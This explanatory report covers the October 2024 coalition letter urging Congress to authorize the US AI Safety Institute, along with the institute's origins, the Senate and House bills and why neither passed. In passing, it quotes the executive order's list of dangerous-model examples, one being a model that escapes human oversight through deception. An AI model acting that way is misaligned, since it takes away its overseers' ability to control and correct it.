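# The October 2024 Coalition Letter Asking Congress to Authorize the US AI Safety Institute

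## The institute and its legal position before the letter

In October 2024 a coalition of companies, trade associations, universities and nonprofits wrote to the leaders of the US Congress about the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small federal office. AISI's job was to test artificial intelligence systems and write guidelines for developing them safely. It was almost a year old, but no act of Congress had created it. The coalition asked Congress to pass one before the year ended, but Congress did not do so. The office continued under the next president with a different name, and in 2026 Congress took up new bills to establish it in law.

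AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and standards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, took its present name in 1988 and has about 3,400 employees, plus a similar number of guest researchers, students and postdocs. Most people rely on its work without knowing it. In her testimony to a House committee, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024), NIST director Laurie Locascio mentioned the cryptography standards that protect credit card numbers sent to shops and the atomic clock that timestamps stock trades. NIST publishes methods and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies.

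NIST's work on AI is much older than AISI. Its researchers were studying speech recognition in the 1990s and later measured bias in facial recognition software. Congress had also given the agency AI duties by statute. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI to the statutes that govern NIST, and NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as a source of such duties. So in October 2024 NIST clearly had legal authority to work on AI, but it was an open question whether it had to keep a dedicated office for testing the most capable models.

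### Which legal act created AISI

Section 4 of Executive Order 14110, on safety and security, contains no instruction to found an institute, though press accounts tend to trace AISI to the order. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) reprints the text. In section 4.1, Biden gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and write procedures for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. He also told NIST to help make testing environments available.

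Later that week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish AISI, through NIST, to support the responsibilities that Biden had just assigned to the department. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain at the time for an international summit on AI safety.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* concludes that AISI was "not a direct output" of the order and that Commerce created it within NIST under powers the department already had. The advocacy group helped lead the coalition behind the letter, so it had a reason to want AISI to be separable from a Democratic president's order, but the text of section 4 supports its conclusion. NIST described AISI's origin more loosely, writing in a release about AISI's strategy that it had established the office "at the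 direction of President Biden." Both descriptions can be true, since a president can tell a department to do something without putting it in an executive order.

AISI's legal basis was the general authority that Congress had given NIST long before. *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, a profile of the agency by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, cites title 15 of the U.S. Code, sections 272 and following, for NIST's basic functions. Those sections allowed NIST to do the kind of work AISI did but did not require that an AISI exist.

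### What it did in its first year

AISI had no leaders for its first few months. On February 7, 2024, Raimondo introduced Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (Husch Blackwell, *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). The next day she announced a consortium of outside organizations to help develop guidelines and measurement methods. It started with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities and civil society groups, and had about 280 by the time the Department of Commerce reviewed the order's first year.

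The consortium was much larger than the institute's own office, which was too small to write standards for a whole industry without the industry's help. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) put the staff at about 30 in January 2025, split between Washington and San Francisco, including recruits from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

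In May 2024 Raimondo released a strategy for AISI based on the premises that the benefits of AI depend on safety and that safety depends on science. There were still no settled ways to measure whether a model was dangerous, and much of AISI's task was to invent them.

Which dangers? Biden's order supplied a list, in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The examples were:

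- a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- a model that escapes human control or oversight through deception.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. Bloomberg Law described AISI as focused on risks to public safety and national security.

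To find such abilities before the public could use them, AISI needed access to unreleased models. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for AISI to receive its major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the companies would do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

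The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Either company could have stopped sharing models without breaking any law. Google, Meta and the other large developers had not signed similar agreements.

By the time of the letter, this testing had produced few public results, and members of Congress had mostly drafts and plans by which to judge AISI. In August, Kelly had described the technical work as yet to begin. On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and disclosed that the American and British institutes had jointly tested it beforehand, but the institutes did not publish their results until November. AISI was a little further along with its written work. In July it had released draft guidelines on how developers of the most capable models can keep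 people from misusing them. Around the same time, NIST had released software for testing models and guidance on generative AI.

AISI had no power to compel companies, so it could not demand a model, require a test or delay a release. The same executive order did contain compulsory measures, but they belonged to the Commerce Secretary. In section 4.2, Biden told the Secretary to require reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models, including the results of their red-team tests. Until the Secretary set a different threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Secretary's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. In September 2024 another Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule to make the reporting regular,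 but never finished it. NIST's part was to write the red-teaming guidance that companies would use.

### Authorizing an office and paying for it

The coalition wanted Congress to *authorize* AISI, which is different from funding it, though people often confuse the two. Congress normally authorizes and funds agencies in separate laws, on separate schedules and through separate committees.

In principle, an authorizing law comes before funding. In it, Congress creates an office, or orders an agency to create one, and defines its duties. The law may also set an amount that later Congresses may spend on the office, but it doesn't provide the money. Authorizing bills often make this clear in their first line. For example, a later bill for the institute would have NIST's director establish it "subject to the availability of appropriations," according to the text on the legislative website Bill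 Sponsor.

An appropriation lets an agency spend a specified amount of money. Congress passes appropriations each year for the coming fiscal year, which runs from October to September. An office that has an authorizing law but no appropriation cannot pay anyone. AISI was in the opposite position, because Congress had funded it without ever authorizing it. The spending law for fiscal year 2024, which Congress passed in March 2024, included up to $10 million to establish AISI, according to FedScoop.

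Congress knew about AISI and had approved money for it, so AISI was not purely a White House project. But the provision only allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on AISI. It gave AISI no duties that would outlast the funding and did not settle the next year's budget.

For fiscal 2025, Biden requested $50 million for AISI and the rest of NIST's work under the order, five times the 2024 figure, though for a wider set of tasks. Locascio asked the House science committee to support the request in May 2024. Cuts to NIST's 2024 budget had already forced a hiring freeze and led to some students and postdocs losing their positions, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). She told the committee that NIST was on track to meet the order's deadlines but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for AISI. Authorization might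 have strengthened the case for more money, because members of Congress find it easier to defend spending on an office whose duties they have written into law, but it would not have solved the funding problem.

### Why the election mattered

Authorization could protect AISI from the executive branch. The letter went out two weeks before the presidential election of November 5, 2024, and Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, had promised to repeal Biden's order.

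A Commerce Secretary, not the order, had created AISI, so repeal would not have closed it automatically. But the next Secretary could close it without a vote in Congress or having to give reasons to a court. Repeal would also remove the list of tasks that AISI had been set up to carry out, which was the simplest explanation of the office's purpose. After Trump revoked the order in January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the staff could carry on until the president told Commerce to change course, but that the office's "underlying justification" had gone.

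A new administration could also change the institute without closing it or going to Congress. It could rename the office, move its staff to other work, or drop the testing of unreleased models and keep only the standards. An authorizing law would have ruled out some of these changes, depending on how precisely Congress wrote the duties. A law that only required NIST to maintain an AI center would have left the Secretary of Commerce broad discretion.

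In October 2024, no law required any administration to keep AISI, though it was far from certain that Trump would want to close it. NIST had support in both parties, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, told Bloomberg Government that it might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across government.

### The network agreed in Seoul

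The uncertainty also mattered abroad, because AISI represented the United States there. Britain had set up its own AI safety institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in early 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union agreed to build an international network of such institutes. Members would share what they learned about testing and try to make their methods compatible, so that they could use each other's findings. The agreement was a statement of intent and did not require any government to keep an institute open.

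Raimondo made the network part of American policy at the same summit. The Department of Commerce announced her plan to bring the institutes together in the San Francisco area, where AISI had recently opened an office. By October the meeting was scheduled for November 20 and 21, about two weeks after the election. AISI would host governments that hoped to work with it for years, though it could not guarantee that it would still exist in the spring.

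## What the letter said and who signed it

The October letter was the third that an overlapping coalition sent to Congress in 2024. Five groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety, organized the first, dated April 23. In the Senate version, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) published, 88 organizations asked the senators in charge of NIST's budget for the additional $47.7 million that the agency wanted for its research account. They complained that Congress had just cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent and that the agency's researchers were improvising in buildings that needed repair.

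By July 29 the coalition wanted a statute. Its leaders were now Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation was an advocacy group launched that March, founded by the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend and Brad Carson, a former congressman and senior defense official. Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) described it as bipartisan and independent of industry.

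The two sponsors and 47 other organizations wrote to the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Commerce and House Science committees, two days before the Senate committee was due to vote on AI bills. They argued mostly on commercial grounds. Many businesses were holding back from AI because they worried about the risks, and voluntary standards could "assist in de-risking adoption" (letter quoted in Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). Companies outside the technology industry had the most to gain, since few of them could design their own tests. The signers did not name a bill, but a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, presented the letter as a call to pass the one by the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell.

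### The argument of the October letter

By October both committees had approved bills, and the coalition wrote to the leaders who could bring them to a vote: Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries in the House, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Republican Leader Mitch McConnell in the Senate. The sponsors dated the letter October 21 and released it the next day. The copy posted by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) has three short paragraphs of argument and 66 names.

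The signers mentioned the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) without choosing between them, and asked the two chambers to agree on a final text. They wanted the institute to concentrate on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation of the resilience and safety of AI systems."

The letter started from the fact that NIST was already doing this work with partners from many sectors. This made the request look modest, because Congress would be authorizing an office that already existed. The description of NIST's work was also accurate, given AISI's consortium and testing agreements.

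The signers also argued that it was essential to carry on NIST's efforts because other countries were founding their own institutes. This is a better argument for funding AISI than for writing it into law. Britain's institute had no statutory powers either, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) pointed out, but it did have money. A week later, SIIA told the same four leaders in a separate letter, *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), that NIST had "nowhere near the level of funding" of its British counterpart and that the United States would increasingly depend on British work.

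The coalition also warned that other countries might "write the rules for this powerful technology." The signers seem to have meant technical standards, since no NIST office could have overruled the European Union's AI Act and they went on to say that a statute would preserve American influence over "science-backed standards." TechNet (2024), an association of technology executives that signed the letter, explained on October 31 that if AISI were secure, American measurement experts would be well placed to argue for American standards in international forums.

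Finally, the signers claimed that a statute, with "the accompanying necessary resources," would give NIST's role "much needed certainty". This was the strongest reason for legislation. But unlike in April, they didn't say how much money they had in mind, and they didn't mention the coming election or Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order.

The sponsors' statements were more forceful. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorization "the single most important AI policy" Congress could pass that year, and an easy one. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, wanted Congress to authorize AISI permanently so the country "does not get left behind in the global AI race."

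Chris MacKenzie, also of Americans for Responsible Innovation, brought up the election and predicted that repealing the order would mean dismantling AISI. This overstated the legal effect of repeal, because AISI did not depend on the order. The Center for AI Policy, another signer, described the danger more precisely in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, which said officials could narrow AISI's work or end it "through simple department-level action."

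The letter mentions national security twice, both times listed with aims such as competitiveness and leadership. The signers did not name a particular frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), test or threat. Two documents released within weeks were more specific. Later in October, the White House issued a national security memorandum that, as the Center for AI Policy noted, made AISI the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing of frontier models. On November 21, SIIA (2024) and ten other groups urged Congress to pass the same two bills and warned of hacking, terrorism, bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents". No AI company signed the November letter. The organizers may not have asked any, but vaguer language probably also made it easier to collect 66 names for the October one.

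### The 66 names

More than half of the signers were companies. The categories below are approximate, since several of the firms would fit in more than one.

| Kind | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and platforms | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Clarifai, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Leela AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chips, hardware and equipment | 12 | AMD, Cisco, GlobalFoundries, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Juniper Networks, Keysight, Lenovo, Micron, Motorola Solutions, Samsung Electronics America, Schneider Electric |
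| Defense contractors | 3 | General Dynamics Information Technology, Lockheed Martin, Palantir |
| Other software, services and investment firms | 12 | A.Capital, Accenture, Autodesk, Canva, GitHub, Indeed, Intuit, Nielsen, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce, SV Angel, Trustible |
| Trade associations | 7 | BSA, Consumer Technology Association, Internet Works, ITI, National Retail Federation, SIIA, TechNet |
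| Universities and university centers | 4 | Capitol Technology University, Carnegie Mellon, Drexel, UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| AI safety and AI policy groups | 7 | AI Policy Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CivAI, Encode Justice, FAR AI |
| Other nonprofits | 10 | Common Crawl Foundation, EleutherAI, FAIR Institute, Federation of American Scientists, Inclusive Abundance Action, Institute for Progress, ITIF Center for Data Innovation, Public Knowledge, SeedAI, Thorn |

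Companies made up 38 of the 66 signatories in October, up from 20 of 49 in July. Of the 28 signatories added since July, 22 were companies, including Anthropic, Google, Intel, Lockheed Martin and Hugging Face. Anthropic and Google had not signed in April either. Intel, Hugging Face, Cisco, GitHub and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had signed in April but not in July, and they signed again in October.

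Eleven of the July letter's signers did not sign the October letter. The best known was the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. The others included the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the Free Software Foundation and the Alliance for Trust in AI. Their absence is weak evidence of opposition, because the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Trust in AI both signed the November letter supporting the two bills. The American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen had supported more money for NIST in April but signed neither of the coalition's later letters on authorizing AISI.

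The number of signatories is only a rough guide to how many companies backed the request. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed individually and also belonged to TechNet, which signed too, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Nvidia, xAI and Apple did not sign in October, though Apple belonged to TechNet.

Support was narrower by April 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and the renamed institute. None of the largest AI developers signed that letter, although Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the comparable letter two years earlier.

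### Why rivals could agree on a voluntary body

Some of the signers had disagreed that summer over binding rules. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety plans and assess the risk of catastrophic harm for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill and TechNet opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Lovely reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) that Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic wanted extensive changes, and Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September, three weeks before the coalition wrote to Congress.

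AISI imposed no such obligations, so a company could support it without giving up much and still decide later how far to cooperate. The safety groups thought it was worth having a team inside the government that could examine models before the public used them, even if the team had no legal force. The Center for AI Policy hoped AISI would lead to standardized safety evaluations.

A federal institute also gave companies an argument against state laws. In an August letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) said that federal agencies, including AISI, were better placed to manage risks such as biological and nuclear weapons. It cited its endorsement of the Senate bill as evidence of progress in Washington. SIIA made the argument more openly, calling authorization essential to "preempt state legislation" that might bring heavy regulation and liability. TechNet endorsed both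 AISI bills in the same letter in which it asked for "full federal preemption", a national law that would override state laws. TechNet was tracking 473 AI bills in state legislatures, up from 69 in 2023.

SIIA also used AISI to argue against a federal bill, the ENFORCE Act, which dealt with export controls for AI. It suggested that Congress instead give AISI time to work out "a more nuanced approach" to models with both civilian and military uses.

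The October letter contains none of this, and its signers did not ask for any limit on state law. Not every company saw voluntary testing as the end point. MLex reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a gathering of safety experts in San Francisco that powerful systems would need mandatory safety testing within the next year or so.

### The objection that such a body suits industry

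If AISI asked so little of companies, it might also do little for the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made this argument about Britain's AI safety institute in May 2024. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given British testers the early access to their latest models that the testers had requested. Testers who did get access could not block a release or attach conditions to it. The researchers compared this to testing new drugs by standards the manufacturer had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

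The American agreements had similar gaps. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that their full texts were not public and that the announcement did not explain what would happen if a company ignored AISI's findings. In TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the leading AI companies were "making the rules". The article cited the companies' seats in AISI's consortium as one example of their influence.

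The week after the letter's release, Paul Winfree, a conservative who had directed budget policy in Trump's first administration, called it "classic regulatory capture" in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (National Review, 2024). He argued that the technology giants were choosing their own regulator and could use it to stifle competitors. This was partly wrong, because AISI was not a regulator and the coalition did not ask Congress to make it one. He also wrote incorrectly that Congress had never appropriated money for AISI.

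His worry about competition is harder to dismiss, because customers and courts can come to expect compliance with a voluntary standard, and large companies can spare more staff to help write one.

The October letter does not address these criticisms, but the coalition had partly answered them in July. It argued that companies are more likely to adopt standards they helped develop, and that a statute would guarantee companies of all sizes a voice. SIIA and TechNet added that authorization would strengthen oversight by Congress, and SIIA noted that Congress could then define the office's purpose. The promise of oversight is a reasonable reply to Winfree's objection that AISI answered to nobody. It does not resolve the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint, because a company could still withhold a model or release one that had done badly in testing. Preventing that would have required legal duties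 on developers, and many of the companies that signed the letter would probably not have signed one that asked for such duties.

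## The two bills and why neither became law

Neither bill the coalition endorsed would have put such duties on developers. Both would have had NIST run an AI office that depended on companies' cooperation. They differed on the office's name, its budget, and what the government could do with information that companies volunteered.

Cantwell introduced the Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), on April 18, 2024, with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and seven other senators, three of them Republicans. In July the Commerce Committee replaced the whole text, and the cited document shows the new version after the struck-out original. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, introduced the House bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), on September 9.

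The House Science Committee amended that bill two days later. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, one change added labor organizations to the groups the office would work with, and the other added privacy and confidentiality to its research topics.

### What each bill would have done

| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
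|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline to set it up | 90 days after enactment | None |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety; support voluntary standards |
| Testing | Assess AI systems and support red-teaming; separate testbeds run with the Department of Energy | Optional evaluations and benchmarking; no testbeds |
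| Money | No sum for the institute | $10 million, for fiscal 2025 only |
| Special hiring of technical experts | Up to 30 people, until the end of 2035 | Existing limit of 15 people, extended from 2027 to 2029 |
| Information from companies | Only the company and the institute may see what the company calls confidential | No secrecy rule, but no agency may use the information to regulate the company that shared it |
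| Enforcement | No new powers | No new powers |
| Foreign participation | Work with allies; no access for entities under the control of certain governments; China excluded from standards alliances | Work with allies and partners; no country excluded by name |
| Expiry | None for the institute; testbeds end after seven years | Whole program ends after six years |

The House sponsors took the word "safety" out of the office's name but used it throughout the bill's list of purposes. Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor and the committee's senior Democrat, said she was disappointed by the new name and that it could cause confusion at home and abroad.

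The Senate committee kept the institute's name but narrowed its role. Under the April version, the institute would have regularly evaluated what AI systems could do, with red-teaming where its director thought it appropriate. Under the July version, its role would only have been "supporting" red-teaming. The committee also changed "safe" development to "reliable and secure" development, and removed both a plan to help agencies track harm caused by AI and the post of a director who would have reported directly to the head of NIST.

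Neither bill expressly required testing before release, which was central to the coalition's request. The Senate bill would have required AISI to assess AI systems using public or volunteered information, but a later administration could have met that duty by testing models already on sale. The House bill listed model evaluation as an optional activity. Either bill would have made AISI harder to abolish, but an unsympathetic Commerce Secretary could still have stopped the work the safety groups valued most.

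The Senate bill's more specific testing provisions were in a separate section on testbeds, which are facilities for running rigorous, repeatable tests. NIST and the Department of Energy would have had a year to set up a joint program drawing on the national laboratories, with classified facilities if necessary. They would have given priority to:

- the ability of AI systems to carry out cyberattacks on their own;
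- security flaws in AI software and beyond;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and threats to infrastructure and energy.

The program would also have let companies volunteer general-purpose models for testing. NIST would normally have had to reimburse the Department of Energy for using its computers and staff, so the testbeds would have needed funding too.

### The argument over $10 million

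Members disagreed mainly about money at the House committee's meeting. The $10 million in the bill matched what Congress had allowed for AISI in 2024 and covered one year of a six-year program. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered a funding amendment and then withdrew it, after pointing out that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million.

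The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, replied that $10 million was more than enough for now, because NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work in 2024. He said removing the figure would amount to "a blank check". He also wrongly described the sum as $10 million per year; the bill authorized nothing after fiscal 2025.

The Senate bill set no funding level for AISI, leaving the amount to each year's appropriators. It would also have created a nonprofit foundation to support NIST with private donations. NIST could have given the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year.

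Official cost estimates gave opponents few arguments against the bills. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) for the Senate committee found that the Senate bill would not affect direct spending (spending that needs no annual appropriation) and would impose no mandates on companies. The office's 2024 document of the same title for the House committee reached the same conclusions about the House bill. The office did not estimate what Congress might later have to appropriate for either bill.

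### What would happen to a dangerous finding

Suppose a developer volunteers an unreleased model, and government testers find that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

The Senate bill let the developer label anything it supplied as confidential and gave officials no way to challenge the label. Only the developer and AISI could then see that material, and nobody could obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. AISI could give other agencies and the public aggregated information with identifying details removed.

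It is unclear whether this secrecy would extend to the finding itself, because the rule covered content that a company "voluntarily provided" and the government would have produced the test result. On a strict reading, AISI could tell the Department of Homeland Security that some model had this ability but not which one. On a looser reading, it could name the model as long as it did not reveal the developer's material. Under a similar rule in the testbed section, only the company and NIST could see confidential material, even though the Department of Energy would be running the program jointly with NIST.

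Under the House bill, more officials could learn of the finding but could do less with it. NIST could tell Homeland Security which model was dangerous, subject to existing laws on trade secrets. Officials could then prepare defenses or ask the developer to wait. But no federal, state, local or tribal agency could regulate the developer using information the developer had shared. An agency that discovered the same danger independently could presumably act on its own evidence.

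A company could also have abused this bar by arguing that once it told NIST about a problem, regulators could no longer use that information against it. The bill preserved existing duties to report information to other agencies but did not explain how those duties fitted with the bar.

Both rules had a sensible purpose, since a company is less likely to volunteer a model if the results may leak or lead to a penalty. But under either bill, the developer could still release the model unless another law already let an agency stop it.

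### Which bill was better

The Future of Life Institute published a comparison of the two bills on November 14, 2024, nine days after the election. In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) judged the Senate bill "marginally better", mainly because of its testbeds and more detailed instructions on testing and security. They wanted Congress to combine the strongest parts of both bills.

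They called the House bill's bar on regulatory use "highly risky" and wanted it removed even if Congress adopted the rest of the bill. They argued that the government should be free to decide whether to intervene if testers found a threat to national security. They also thought $10 million was too little, but they preferred the House bill's broader mission and its requirement for an annual report on the whole center's budget and goals.

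Tsalidis and Klein had several objections to the Senate bill:

- AISI needed an exception to the confidentiality rule so that it could warn the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.
- Donors to the new foundation might gain influence over the research.
- The exclusion of China could block useful cooperation on safety.

On the last point, they reasoned that American companies often publish their models openly, so China already learns from the United States, and the United States might learn something in return through formal contact. The exclusion was fairly narrow. The bill directed NIST to seek standards alliances but barred China from joining them until the US Trade Representative found that China was keeping its World Trade Organization commitments. Americans could still work in international standards bodies to which China belonged. A separate clause denied AISI's resources to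 entities under the control or influence of certain foreign governments.

Their comparison of staffing was mistaken. They wrote that AISI could have 30 staff members under the Senate bill and 15 under the House bill, and that both totals were too small. These numbers are limits on NIST's special authority to hire "critical technical experts" outside the normal federal process. Neither bill limited ordinary staff. The original Senate text let the director hire as many full-time employees as seemed appropriate and provided for the technical experts in a separate paragraph. AISI's staff of about 30 was already twice the existing limit. The Senate bill's higher limit would have helped NIST compete with companies for a few specialists but would not have determined AISI's size.

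### Ted Cruz's opposition

The main opponent in the Senate was Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. He filed dozens of amendments after the committee had already postponed its vote several times, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations in Biden's executive order and similar documents. The committee did not adopt it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the committee approved the bill on July 31 by voice vote, so there is no count of votes for or against.

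Cruz explained his opposition in an opening statement that day, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. Like Winfree a few months later, he argued that the process was regulatory capture. In his account, rich AI companies exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and applauded rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. He said the most extreme dangers were "all theoretical". He thought the committee was following Europe toward heavy regulation and would push innovation to China. He preferred narrow laws against specific harms, such as his own bill on fake sexual images of real people.

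The Senate bill gave AISI no new power over anyone, so the charge of heavy regulation did not fit it. The charge was fairer against S. 3312, another bill on the committee's agenda that day. According to the Congressional Budget Office, S. 3312 would have required some developers to certify that they met federal testing standards, and violators could have faced fines. Cruz also objected to AISI itself. MeriTalk reported that he called it "radical" and said that White House political officials and people from large technology companies ran it.

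Other Republicans disagreed with Cruz. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a sponsor of the Senate bill, used her office's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* to stress the role of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the search for regulations that held back AI. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill that week, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the House bill's supporters. Cruz saw endorsements like these as part of the problem.

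He did win some changes, including section 305, which reflected his complaint about company employees in government. It would have required outside fellows and contractors doing AI work under the act to certify that they would not perform core government functions, and inspectors general to check each year who was paying those workers.

Section 304 was more contentious. Within seven days of the bill's passage, the president would have had to forbid federal agencies from adopting any policy or guidance that encouraged 13 listed ideas. The first nine were about race and sex in general, such as the idea that one race is superior or that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". The last four were about AI. Agencies could no longer have recommended that developers:

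- design systems to prevent disparate impacts, meaning worse results for a group such as women or a racial minority;
- adjust their input data for that purpose;
- assess such impacts before putting a system into use.

Agencies also could not have encouraged reviews of developers' data to make sure a system matched the government's view of bias or misinformation.

Cruz saw the bill as extending the regulatory approach of Biden and the Democrats, and section 304 would have removed one part of that approach across the government. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that the section was meant to undo protections in Biden's order. Tsalidis and Klein thought it could keep AISI from studying political bias in AI models and make it harder to bring AI systems into line with existing discrimination law. NIST might still have been able to measure whether face-recognition systems made more errors on some groups,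 as it had for years, but it could not have advised developers to run the same check before selling their systems.

The version of the Senate bill that the coalition endorsed in October included section 304, and Cruz still opposed the bill. The House bill had no such section, so negotiators could have left section 304 out of a final text, but they would probably have lost some Republican votes.

### The attempt to attach the bills to other legislation

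With little time left for separate debates, supporters looked for a larger bill that Congress had to pass, most likely the annual defense bill. In September, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had filed a package of 93 amendments to that bill, some of them on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024). In NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, members of both parties said after the election that they were hopeful about making AISI permanent, perhaps through the defense bill, and Obernolte was "very optimistic".

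Johnson and Schumer, two of the four leaders the coalition had written to, worked on a deal to add AI measures to such a bill. The effort had failed by December 7, when negotiators released the final text of the defense bill, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The negotiators also left out the CREATE AI Act, a bill on computing resources for researchers, according to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). The remaining AI provisions mostly concerned the military's own use of AI, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024).

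Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) attributed the failure to a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, and cited the Senate's AISI bill as an example of what they had blocked. Congressional leaders are usually reluctant to add a bill to must-pass legislation when one of the committee's two senior members objects, so Cruz's opposition mattered more than one vote. He was also about to become chair because Republicans had won control of the Senate.

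Schumer's account was similar but put more weight on the election. He said that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation before the end of the year, and that Senate Republicans then walked away, according to Axios' *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024). Schumer had an obvious interest in blaming Republicans, but his explanation is plausible because they could expect to write their own bill within weeks, under a Republican president.

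The two accounts are consistent, but neither shows how much AISI itself mattered to the outcome. Schumer was describing a wider set of AI bills, and AISI might have done better alone. The House and Senate still had to agree on a name, a budget and the ban on regulatory use, but none of the reports cites those differences as a reason the bills failed.

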